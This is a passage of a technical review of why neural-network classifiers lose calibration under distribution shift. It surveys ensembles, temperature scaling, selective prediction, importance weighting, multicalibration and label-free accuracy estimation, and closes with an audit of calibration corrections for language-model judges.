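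Networks trained on the same labels mostly agree on inputs like those in the training data. Training doesn't force them to agree elsewhere, so their different starting weights affect their predictions more as inputs become less like the training data. Averaging these differing predictions lowers an ensemble's confidence under shift, even if each network's confidence hardly changes. In the 2019 benchmark, the ensembles were also the most accurate under corruption, which further narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

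An ensemble can be overconfident when its members agree on a wrong answer. If all five networks mistake a deer for a horse, the ensemble is as confident as they are. It can also be underconfident if its members disagree but the majority is nearly always right. This may be why temperature scaling did slightly better under the mildest CIFAR-10 corruptions, with a lower-quartile ECE of 0.022 against 0.031 for the ensemble, though ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

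An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by training single networks with twice as many filters. The wider networks were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Ensembles kept improving up to 50 networks, but five networks gave most of the benefit, with five times the computation and storage of one.

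### Newer and larger networks

The 2019 benchmark compared methods on a few fixed network designs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) compared the designs themselves, using 180 image classifiers from 16 families. These included AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and two newer designs without convolutions, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer.

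Besides ImageNet-C, the experiments used three test sets of unaltered images. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes, and ImageNet-A contains images selected because they are hard for a ResNet-50 to classify.

Calibration still got worse with stronger corruption, as in 2019, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images, but in most families they were better calibrated under strong corruption. For some of the newest families, calibration declined so slowly that Minderer and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy a bigger problem in practice.

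They also found that models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet kept that position on the other test sets. Ovadia and colleagues had concluded that good calibration on source data usually does not carry over to shifted data. The two findings are compatible because the first is about differences between network designs and the second is about ways of correcting or averaging a given design. A better design may help on every test set even if a correction fitted to clean images helps only on clean images.

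More pretraining data did not explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one ResNet-based model on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images before adapting it to ImageNet, and its ECE after temperature scaling was about 0.018 in all three cases. They suspected that architecture mattered more, and hoped that good calibration on source data would generally carry over to unanticipated shifts. Two studies from August 2026 test whether it does on shifts that ImageNet-C does not contain.

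### New subtypes of familiar classes

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) studies inputs from unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. For example, a classifier that has learned "vehicle" from cars and airplanes may have to classify a ship. The photograph is sharp and the classifier can choose the correct label, so perfect calibration remains possible.

Su and colleagues' largest dataset by number of training images, ImageNet-25, has 25 broad categories. The networks trained on 383 subtypes and classified images from 3,872 others. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 each use two subtypes per category for training and two for testing. In iNaturalist-25, the categories are biological orders, with 3,427 species for training and another 3,427 for testing. Su and colleagues trained five network designs from random starting weights, and all became more overconfident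 on new subtypes. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 in percentage points. The last column shows how much the network's confidence fell when corrupting familiar images reduced its accuracy by the same amount.

| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen | Confidence lost under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 | 18.6 |
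| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 | 19.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 | 23.1 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 | 8.3 |

For the last column, Su and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to images of the seen subtypes. They estimated how strong each corruption would have to be to reduce the network's accuracy as much as the new subtypes did, then averaged the drops in confidence at those strengths. Matching the accuracy losses matters because a more damaging shift would normally reduce confidence more. On average across the four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and by 9.9 points under new subtypes.

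Corruption lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average. Confidence needed to fall by roughly as much for the networks to stay as well calibrated as before, but neither fall in confidence was that large. Corruption therefore made the networks overconfident too, though less so than new subtypes did.

The contrast between 17.3 and 9.9 also depends on how the network was trained. When Su and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, froze it and fitted a new last layer on ImageNet-25, the two kinds of shift had nearly the same effect:

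| Confidence lost per point of accuracy lost | New subtypes | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from random weights | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The pretrained network was still badly calibrated on new subtypes. Its ECE was 12.8 points higher on them than on seen subtypes, compared with a gap of 19.2 points for the network trained from scratch. The finding that networks grow overconfident on new subtypes is therefore more robust than the finding that they respond less to new subtypes than to corruption. The second finding may not apply to the many deployed image classifiers that start from pretrained networks. Su and colleagues compared new subtypes with corruption only for ResNet-50, and on iNaturalist-25 only three corruptions were mild enough to match the small loss of accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run, though a second run gave similar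 calibration gaps.

Overconfidence varied widely across categories. ImageNet-25 includes 117 seen subtypes of dog, and accuracy fell only from 98.7% on those to 96.0% on unseen ones, with an ECE of 2.2 points. For big cats, with three seen subtypes, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, and ECE rose to 80.6 points. When Su and colleagues increased the number of seen subtypes per category from one to four, keeping the number of training images fixed, the difference in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23. This suggests that more varied training examples reduce overconfidence.

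### Satellite images under cloud

The other August study, *Beyond Accuracy*, tested pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images. Lehmann and colleagues compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They kept the encoders frozen and trained only a final linear layer for each task. The main tests used four classification datasets and three simulated disturbances (cloud with shadow, sensor noise and motion blur), each at five strengths.

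On clean images, the satellite and photograph encoders performed about equally well, with accuracies of 0.847 and 0.839 and ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. Under cloud at the third of five levels, average accuracy across all encoders fell to 0.34, and ECE rose to 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the photograph encoders. Nearly every encoder was overconfident, and the satellite encoders had the larger average error at every strength of every disturbance.

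Calibration on clean images barely predicted calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings on clean images and at the third cloud level had a τ of 0.07 for ECE and 0.39 for accuracy.

This seems to contradict the 2021 result that the best models on ImageNet stay among the best elsewhere. Part of the explanation may be that the clean ECEs were all between 0.020 and 0.064 and three of the four test sets had only about a thousand images, so chance could easily have changed the order. The 2021 comparison, by contrast, included models as different as AlexNet and ViT. Even so, the encoders' ECEs at the third cloud level ranged from 0.09 to 0.65, and their clean ECEs did not predict these large differences.

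The benefits of size and newer design did not hold consistently either. At the third level of all three disturbances, the larger of two ViT encoders was better calibrated than the smaller, as the 2021 results would suggest, but the larger of two OLMo-Earth satellite encoders was worse calibrated. In the subtype study, ViT had the largest rise in ECE on ImageNet-25 and Living-17, and nearly the largest on Nonliving-26. Su and colleagues had trained this ViT from scratch, whereas the ViT models in the 2021 comparison had been pretrained on large labelled collections, so ViT's good calibration may depend on such pretraining.

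Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders stay confident because their features change too little when images are disturbed. They compared features of clean and disturbed images using a similarity measure that is 1 when the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another. The satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and the photograph encoders 0.61. If the features hardly change, the last layer receives nearly the same input and produces nearly the same confidence, even when the disturbance has removed the information needed to identify the right class.

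The evidence for this is correlational, as the study acknowledges. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had rigid features but the smallest share of confident errors on strongly displaced images. The satellite encoders also differ from those pretrained on ordinary photographs in architecture, size and training methods. Pretraining on ordinary photographs often includes artificial blur and colour changes, so those encoders may simply have been trained on more damaged images.

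### Corrections fitted to familiar data

Temperature scaling made almost no difference under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues fitted one temperature per encoder and dataset to 400 clean images. At the third cloud level, scaling changed the satellite encoders' average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 and the photograph encoders' from 0.241 to 0.251. Heavier cloud raised the unscaled averages to 0.56 and 0.39. The encoders were already fairly well calibrated on clean images, so fitting to those images produced little correction.

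The averages combine changes in opposite directions. At the third level, temperature scaling reduced ECE by 0.066 for the Prithvi encoder and increased it by 0.069 for the Swin-Tiny encoder, whose uncorrected ECE of 0.09 had been the lowest. This would happen if Prithvi had been overconfident on clean images and Swin-Tiny underconfident. Temperature scaling would then lower Prithvi's confidence, which also helps under cloud, and raise Swin-Tiny's, which makes it more overconfident there. The same process could explain why temperature scaling made results worse on the advertising data in 2019.

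Su and colleagues also found that temperature scaling helped most where the network was already overconfident on familiar data. On iNaturalist-25, where ResNet-50 had an ECE of 10.3 points on seen species, temperature scaling reduced its ECE on new species from 19.3 to 8.3. On ImageNet-25, where its ECE on seen subtypes was 2.5 points, temperature scaling reduced its ECE on new ones only from 21.7 to 17.8. A more flexible correction with separate settings for each class did worse than a single temperature on new subtypes in three of the four datasets, possibly because it overfitted the familiar data.

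As a diagnostic, they then fitted a temperature to the labelled images of new subtypes. The best temperatures were about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for familiar subtypes, and reduced ECE on the new subtypes to between 2 and 5 points. A single temperature could therefore remove most of the calibration error on new subtypes, as in the running example, but applying it to every input would have raised ECE on familiar subtypes to about 10 points.

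The satellite study's ensembles gave weaker results than the 2019 ensembles. At the third cloud level they reduced ECE for most encoders, by 0.093 in the best case, but large errors remained. At the heaviest level they made several encoders worse, including Prithvi. Each ensemble consisted of five linear last layers on the same frozen features, so if the features did not reflect a cloud, all five layers received the same misleading input. The result shows the limits of this low-compute substitute for several fully separate encoders, but not how well the separate encoders would do.

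Lehmann and colleagues had more success under cloud when they replaced the linear layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible functions. This change roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but raised ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the satellite's images are cloudy.

### Declining uncertain cases

A user who cannot correct the probabilities might still reject the least confident predictions and send those cases to a person, as the hospital does. Researchers call this selective prediction, and its success depends on how consistently the model gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

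*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares a classifier with one that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$ and it keeps a share $c$ of its predictions, perfect ranking would give the kept predictions an accuracy of

$$\min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right)$$

In the running example, the 0.9 threshold keeps 70% of the source predictions, which are 95% accurate, and 40% of the shifted ones, which are 75% accurate. Perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy in both cases, so the shortfall grows from 5 points to 25. If the user keeps the same share of predictions, a correction that preserves the order of the confidences cannot reduce this shortfall. The 2025 paper shows this more generally, and in its experiments temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*,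 a thesis that includes the same analysis, Rabanser (2025) therefore calls for methods that improve the ordering. One of his methods combines predictions from several stages of a single training run, which avoids training several models for a deep ensemble.

The satellite study measured how much accuracy improved when models declined their least confident 10% of predictions. The gain fell towards zero as disturbances grew stronger, and a few encoders were slightly less accurate on the predictions they kept than on the full set. This drop exaggerates how much the confidence ranking worsened, because even a perfect ranking raises accuracy less when most answers are wrong. If the declined 10% were all errors, accuracy would rise by about 9 percentage points from 84%, but by less than 2 from 15%.

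Lehmann and colleagues also used a measure called eAURC, which averages the excess error over all possible shares of accepted cases, relative to perfect ranking. Zero is best. If confidence ordered the answers at random, the score would be about $-a \log a$, which gives a rough scale for their results:

| Condition | Accuracy | Measured eAURC | eAURC for random order | Measured as a share of random |
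|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.15 | 26% |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.37 | 51% |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.28 | 71% |

The random-order figures use average accuracy over encoders and datasets, so the shares are approximate. They suggest that confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones under heavy cloud, but much less than on clean images. Ranking also got worse on new subtypes. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, Su and colleagues found that the probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.93 to 0.78. On iNaturalist-25, where accuracy fell less, it dropped from 0.90 to 0.85.

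Accuracy may matter more than calibration when choosing between two models. Minderer and colleagues compared two models in selective prediction by a weighted total of errors and declined cases. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower total at every relative weight on errors they tried, as long as users declined no more than 70% of cases. This is a good reason to ignore calibration differences of under one percentage point, but models of similar accuracy can differ in calibration by much more under shift, as the satellite encoders did.

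### What artificial corruptions can show

An artificially corrupted test set contains the same scenes as the clean one, so a change in calibration must come from the corruption and not from a harder selection of pictures. The experimenter can also increase the corruption's strength gradually, as Su and colleagues did to match the loss of accuracy.

However, the strength levels have no fixed meaning outside the experiment. In the satellite study, the third level of cloud reduced average accuracy to 34%, while the third level of motion blur left it at 66%. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted cloud opacity for each dataset and used the same blur widths for images of different resolution, so the same level of either disturbance represented different physical conditions in different datasets. An ECE of 0.40 at the third cloud level is evidence of serious overconfidence, but it is not an estimate of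 the error a satellite operator would see over a year of real weather.

Corruption can also destroy the information needed to classify an image. The heaviest simulated cloud covers the whole image, and a viewer might be unable to tell a forest from a harbour. A calibrated classifier can then do little better than report how common each class is. Calibration errors at this level show that a model's probabilities don't reflect how little information is left, which is a different failure from being miscalibrated on images that a person could still read.

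Natural shifts often leave the image looking normal. Su and colleagues' test reveals that a network is nearly always right about new kinds of dog and nearly always wrong about new kinds of big cat, which a corruption test would not show. Their test too is artificial in one respect, because they chose which subtypes to withhold from training.

Some results agree across artificial and natural shifts. In the 2021 comparison, model families ranked in largely the same order on natural test sets as on ImageNet. EarthShift, a benchmark cited by Lehmann and colleagues, tested eight satellite models on new regions, sensors and time periods. Satellite pretraining gave no accuracy advantage in that benchmark or in their own study. But EarthShift reports only accuracy, so Lehmann and colleagues' finding that satellite pretraining goes with greater overconfidence is still based on simulated cloud, noise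 and blur.

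## Why calibration does not carry over, and which assumptions restore it

The classifiers in these experiments became miscalibrated under shift even though their weights stayed the same. This is partly because accuracy at a confidence level is an average over all the inputs that receive that confidence, and a shift changes how often each of those inputs occurs.

### When the mix of inputs changes

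Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to two kinds of photograph. Half show daylight scenes, which it classifies correctly 95% of the time, and half show dusk scenes, which it classifies correctly 65% of the time. The model is calibrated at this level:

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.65 = 0.80$$

In winter, only 10% of the photographs at this level show daylight and 90% show dusk. Accuracy falls to

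$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.65 = 0.68$$

The model is now overconfident by 12 points, although its chance of answering correctly on any given photograph has not changed. This is covariate shift in the strict sense, because only the frequencies of the inputs have changed. In a yes-or-no task, the entropy of these predictions would stay the same, so a check for rising uncertainty would not detect the problem. A shift to 90% daylight photographs would instead raise accuracy to 92% and make the model underconfident by 12 points.

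More generally, let $a(x)$ be the probability that the model's answer to input $x$ is correct. Accuracy at confidence $p$ is the average of $a(x)$ over the inputs with that confidence, weighted by how often they occur:

$$A(p) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,\hat{p}(x)=p} \pi(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_{x:\,\hat{p}(x)=p} \pi(x)}$$

Covariate shift changes $\pi(x)$ but not $a(x)$. If $a(x) = p$ for every input in the sum, the average is $p$ whatever the frequencies are. A model whose confidence is exactly right for each input therefore stays calibrated under any covariate shift. Ordinary calibration requires only that the values of $a(x)$ average to $p$. If these values differ, a shift towards inputs with a lower $a(x)$ makes the model overconfident by up to the difference between $p$ and the lowest $a(x)$, which is 15 points in the example.

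The model would have stayed calibrated in winter if it had reported 0.95 for daylight scenes and 0.65 for dusk scenes. At the opposite extreme, the forecaster who always reports the base rate of 30% stays calibrated only as long as it rains on 30% of days.

### Where training data are missing

A network may come close to the exact probabilities for common inputs, but training hardly constrains it elsewhere. Training minimizes the average loss over the source distribution,

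$$\sum_x \pi_s(x)\,\ell(x)$$

where $\pi_s(x)$ is the frequency of input $x$ in the source data and $\ell(x)$ is the network's expected loss on it. An input that never occurs in the source data adds nothing to this sum. Two networks can therefore have the same training loss and give opposite answers to that input, each with 99% confidence. Deep ensembles exploit such disagreement, but nothing in the training pulls the confidence of either network towards its accuracy.

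A real shift usually combines both problems. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes a network trained on postal digits and house numbers and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST. After calibration on the source data, the network's ECE was 1.5 percentage points on that data and 16.2 on MNIST. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from a changed mix of familiar inputs and how much from unfamiliar ones. This matters for repairs because the labelled source data contain enough information to correct for a changed mix but not for unfamiliar inputs.

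### Reweighting the source data

If only the mix has changed, a developer can count each labelled source case in proportion to how much more common such cases have become. With $\pi_t(x)$ for the frequency of $x$ in the new, or target, distribution, the importance weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{\pi_t(x)}{\pi_s(x)}$$

In the example, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for daylight scenes and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for dusk scenes. Among 1,000 source photographs at the 0.8 level, the model classifies 475 daylight and 325 dusk scenes correctly. The weighted number of correct answers is 0.2 × 475 + 1.8 × 325 = 680 out of a total weight of 1,000. This gives the winter accuracy of 68% without using any labels from winter.

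The same identity holds for any loss with a finite average, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove for recalibrated scores:

$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(X, Y)] = \mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\,\ell(X, Y)]$$

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift and overlapping support, meaning that every input that can occur in the target distribution can also occur in the source. Otherwise, computing the weight, which is the ratio of target density to source density, would require dividing by zero.

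In practice nobody knows the two frequencies for an input as complex as a photograph. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate the weights with a second classifier, which learns to tell source inputs from unlabelled target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability $c$ of coming from the target, the weight is $c/(1-c)$. A dusk photograph would get $c = 0.64$ and a weight of 1.8. The developer then fits a temperature to the source data with these weights. In a yes-or-no version of the example, the temperature would be 1.84, which turns a confidence of 0.8 into 0.68. This correction suits only the winter mix, so the developer would have to refit it in spring.

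Weighting becomes unreliable when the source and target data overlap little. Suppose dusk scenes made up 1% of the source photographs and 90% of the target ones. Each dusk photograph would have a weight of 90, and a sample of 1,000 source photographs would contain about ten of them. A common formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives about 12, so the weighted estimate would be about as precise as one from 12 equally weighted photographs. In the original example, where the two kinds of scene were equally common in the source, the effective size was about 610.

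One compromise is to raise every weight to a power between zero and one. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of exponent as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance that large weights cause. With an exponent of one half, the estimate for the winter photographs would be 72.5%, about two thirds of the way from 80% to the true 68%. The best exponent depends on things the developer does not know, such as how severe the shift is and how accurate the estimated weights are.

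Park and colleagues assume that the weights are bounded, but acknowledge that they may not be. To make bounded weights more likely, they train the network to produce features whose distributions look the same on source and target data. But these features may no longer distinguish daylight from dusk. The weights would then be bounded, but they would all be close to one, so the method would leave the confidence at 0.8. The chance of a correct answer given the features would have fallen from 80% to 68%, so the covariate shift assumption would no longer hold for the features.

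### Calibrating in many domains and groups

A developer who has no data from the target can still prepare for a range of possible shifts. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes calibrating a model separately on each of several domains, such as hospitals. In its example, a classifier gives certain patients a 90% probability of illness, but 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. These errors could cancel out if the hospitals' data were pooled, but they suggest that the classifier relies on a feature whose relationship to illness varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

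If the classifier is calibrated in every hospital, it is also calibrated on any mixture of their patients, whatever the proportions. In each hospital, the outcome occurs for 90% of the patients given a score of 0.9, so it also occurs for 90% of such patients in the mixture. A new hospital is usually not a mixture of the old ones, and for that case Wald and colleagues need much stronger assumptions.

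The main theorem of Wald and colleagues concerns linear classifiers. It assumes that some features have the same relation to the illness in every hospital, while others, called spurious features, have a relation that differs between hospitals. It also assumes that all features are normally distributed given illness status, that the share of ill patients is the same everywhere, and that each hospital provides unlimited data. If there are $d$ spurious features and the classifier is calibrated in more than $2d$ hospitals that differ enough from one another, it must give the spurious features zero weight. It is then calibrated in every hospital that meets the assumptions, including new ones. With ten spurious features, this takes at least 21 hospitals. Wald and colleagues regard the theorem as motivation for their methods, not as a full justification.

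One of their practical methods penalizes the model during training for miscalibration in any domain. They tested it on finding tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had contributed no training data. The penalty raised accuracy from 66.7% with ordinary training to 75.8%, although the ordinary results varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 14 points over four runs. A simpler correction, which minimized the worst error in any training hospital, reached 71.2%, the same as a correction fitted to the pooled hospitals. These results are encouraging for accuracy, but they do not show whether the model's probabilities were right in the new hospital, because the main experiments report only accuracy on unseen domains.

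Multicalibration extends the idea from a few domains to a large collection of groups, which may overlap, such as "women over 60" and "patients scanned at night". The model has to be calibrated within every one. *Multi-CATE* (2024) traces the notion to research on fairness, where the aim was to protect subgroups from systematically wrong predictions. It is also useful under covariate shift, because a shift amounts to giving some inputs more weight. If $q(X)$ is the predicted probability of a yes-or-no outcome $Y$, and a collection of weight functions satisfies

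$$\mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\,(Y - q(X))] = 0 \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in the collection}$$

then the importance-weighting identity implies that the average prediction equals the average outcome on every target distribution whose weight belongs to the collection. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which of these targets will occur. Kim and colleagues proved a version of this in 2022 under the name universal adaptability. As *HappyMap* (2023) explains, their predictor is about as accurate as the best reweighting in the collection, even though it never uses data from the target.

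That guarantee covers only the overall average, so the predictions could still be too high at one level and too low at another. Calibration at each level also requires the condition to hold when the average covers only the inputs with a given prediction. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem on when multicalibration itself transfers, with a condition on how far the true weight function lies from the nearest one in the collection.

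For the photographs, the groups "daylight" and "dusk" would be enough, because a model calibrated within each group could not give both a confidence of 0.8. But someone has to specify the dusk group, or choose a collection of groups rich enough to include it, before dusk photographs become common. A rich collection also requires many labels. If detecting a ten-point error takes about 500 cases, as in the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, checking 100 separate groups would take about 50,000 labeled cases. A group missing from the source data cannot be checked.

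Calibrating a model within groups defined by inputs also does not ensure that it stays calibrated when the relation between inputs and answers changes. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) therefore defines groups by inputs and answers together. This covers more shifts, but the developer must still specify in advance how that relation could change.

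### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled target data and may hope to use them to estimate how far accuracy has fallen. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, which equals its accuracy if the model is calibrated. On shifted data this estimate is usually too high because the model is overconfident.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates the loss of accuracy from the fall in average confidence between the source and the target. It converts one into the other with a linear regression fitted on other shifts for which labels are available. The basic version skips the regression and counts each point of lost confidence as one point of lost accuracy.

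In the running example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, average confidence falls from 87% to 78%. The basic version subtracts this 9-point drop from the source accuracy of 87% and predicts 78%, while the true accuracy is 63.5%. This is no better than using average confidence, because the model was calibrated on the source data. The subtraction helps when a model is overconfident on source data, since it removes that part of the error. The regression can remove more of the error if accuracy falls faster than confidence on the labelled shifts.

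Guillory and colleagues tested 12 ImageNet networks on six natural shifts, such as sketches, video frames and newly collected photographs. They fitted the regression only on artificial corruptions. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy in percentage points.

| Estimate of target accuracy | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Same as source accuracy | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 47.6 |
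| Change in confidence, with regression | 5.0 | 38.9 |

Using the change in confidence without a regression gave an error of 7.2 points on the natural shifts, and a regression on the change in entropy gave an error of 7.5 points. No method was accurate on the deliberately hard images of ImageNet-A. Refitting the regression on natural shifts reduced the ImageNet-A error to 29.3 points, which shows how much the estimate depends on the shifts used to fit the regression.

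Experiments by Su and colleagues on new subtypes suggest how the regression could mispredict accuracy. Their ResNet-50 lost 30.3 points of accuracy both under corruption and on new subtypes, but its confidence fell by 18.6 points under corruption and only 11.1 on new subtypes. A rule based on the corruption results would therefore predict that accuracy on the new subtypes fell by about 18 points to 73%, when it actually fell to 61%.

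Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate target accuracy without the regression. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source predictions above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target predictions above the same threshold is their estimate of target accuracy. In the running example, source accuracy is 87%, so the rule counts all the source predictions with 0.95 confidence and 85% of those with 0.75. On the shifted data, the same rule gives 40% + 0.85 × 35%, or about 70%, which is closer to the truth than 78% but still too high.

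After temperature scaling on source data, the entropy-based version of this method had an average error of 0.8 points on natural ImageNet shifts, compared with 5.8 for the basic change in confidence. Its errors were much larger on unseen subtypes, at 11.4 points for the Living-17 dataset and 18.3 for Nonliving-26. The other methods did worse on both datasets, with average confidence off by 26 and 30 points.

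Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would reveal only the average calibration gap, not the gaps at separate confidence levels.

### Choosing a correction by difficulty

If a fall in confidence shows roughly how hard the new data are, it can also guide the choice of a correction. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) points out that the best temperature depends on how many errors the model makes on the calibration data. The negative log-likelihood penalizes confident errors heavily, so data with more of them need a higher temperature.

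They begin with 25,000 labelled source images, on which their network is right about 79% of the time. From these they build a second, harder set by keeping all the errors and only one correct answer for every ten errors, which lowers accuracy to 9%. They fit one temperature to the original set, $T_e$, and another to the hard set, $T_h$. For new data, they combine the two:

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_e} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_h} \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on target}}{\text{average confidence on source}}$$

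On source data $\alpha$ is 1, so the method applies the usual correction. As average confidence falls, the temperature moves towards the one for the hard set. The same method works with other corrections, including Spline, which fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy. The next table gives ECE in percentage points for a ResNet-152.

| Test set | Spline | Spline with adaptive ensemble |
|---|---|---|
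| ImageNetV2, one version | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 19.6 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.4 | 31.1 |

For this network, the method improved calibration in 15 of 18 combinations of correction and shifted test set and left it nearly unchanged on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It also did better than deep ensembles on the strongest image corruptions. Its weakness is that $\alpha$ is calculated from the same confidences that need correcting. In the running example, $\alpha$ is 0.78/0.87, or 0.90. Even if the hard set required equal probabilities for every class, the combined temperature would be only 1.12, while the shifted data require 2.7. Average confidence would fall from 78% to 76%, still far above the accuracy of 63.5%.

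Zou and colleagues found that their weight was close to the best one on moderately hard data and further from it on very hard data such as ImageNet-A. They assume that the target lies between the two calibration sets in difficulty, and they concede that confidence may describe some shifts poorly. The hard set also consists of ordinary source images that the network got wrong. It has a higher error rate but contains no sketches or new subtypes, and the network's confidence in its errors on those may be quite different.

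### Why unlabelled data cannot certify calibration

Each of these methods relies on an assumption that links the target to the source. Even a better method would need such an assumption, because different target distributions can produce the same unlabelled data.

Afrin and Shihab give a short proof. Suppose that all target inputs are identical and that the answer is "yes" with probability 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in another. Both worlds have the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data, so any procedure must output the same probability $q$ in both. Its calibration errors are $|q - 1/4|$ and $|q - 3/4|$, and at least one of these is 1/4 or more. If the probabilities were 0 and 1 instead, at least one error would be 1/2 or more.

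The X-ray example from the introduction shows that both worlds can be quite ordinary. Suppose the shadow appears in 50% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. In the source hospital, where half the patients are sick, about 28% of X-rays show it. In a new clinic only about 7% do. There are at least two explanations:

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The chance of illness given a shadow | The chance of a shadow given illness or health |
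| X-rays with a shadow | 7% | 7% |
| Patients with a shadow who are sick | 91% | 34% |
| Calibration gap at 91% confidence | 0 | +57 points |

A classifier that reports 91% for every shadow is calibrated in one case and badly overconfident in the other. More unlabelled X-rays would not show which case applies, since they would look the same in both. A doctor might know, for example because the clinic screens healthy people, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

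Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, for an arbitrary classifier, the labelled source distribution and the unlabelled target distribution determine target accuracy only if they and the assumptions about the shift together determine $\pi_t(Y \mid X)$ completely. This means that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. A developer who knew only that the shift was either covariate shift or label shift could not choose a method that was right for both.

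Unlabelled data can still rule out some repairs. If a classifier perfectly separates source inputs from target inputs, the two distributions do not overlap, so importance weighting cannot correct for the shift. But no amount of unlabelled data can confirm that $\pi(Y \mid X)$ has stayed the same.

### A test on language-model judges

Labelled cases from the target remove the need for such a link if they are sampled at random and the target doesn't change again. Afrin and Shihab compared this remedy with several others in a September 2026 audit of language-model judges, which grade other models' answers. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and stated the probability that the candidate was correct.

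The main experiment used eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, code and summarization. Each task had 40 items. For every judge, Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on 24 items from one task and tested it on 24 items from another, for a total of 448 transfers. The other 16 items from the target task served as a small labelled sample. Besides temperature scaling, they tried Platt scaling, which also fits an offset that moves all the probabilities up or down.

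| Correction | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.393 |
| Temperature, source task | −0.147 | 13% | 0.281 |
| Temperature, all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% | 0.271 |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% | 0.254 |
| Platt, source task | −0.052 | 34% | 0.371 |
| Platt, source task with importance weights | −0.052 | 34% | 0.371 |
| Platt, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% | 0.257 |
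| Label-shift correction | +0.023 | 49% | 0.439 |

Sixteen target labels gave the best result. The abstract compares target-fitted temperature scaling, which made 9% of transfers worse, with source-fitted Platt scaling, which made 34% worse, but these differ in method as well as labels. Switching from source to target labels reduced the share of transfers made worse from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely, and from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling. The offset in Platt scaling is a likely reason for its larger reduction, because it adjusts the judge to how often answers are correct in the source task, and that share differs between tasks.

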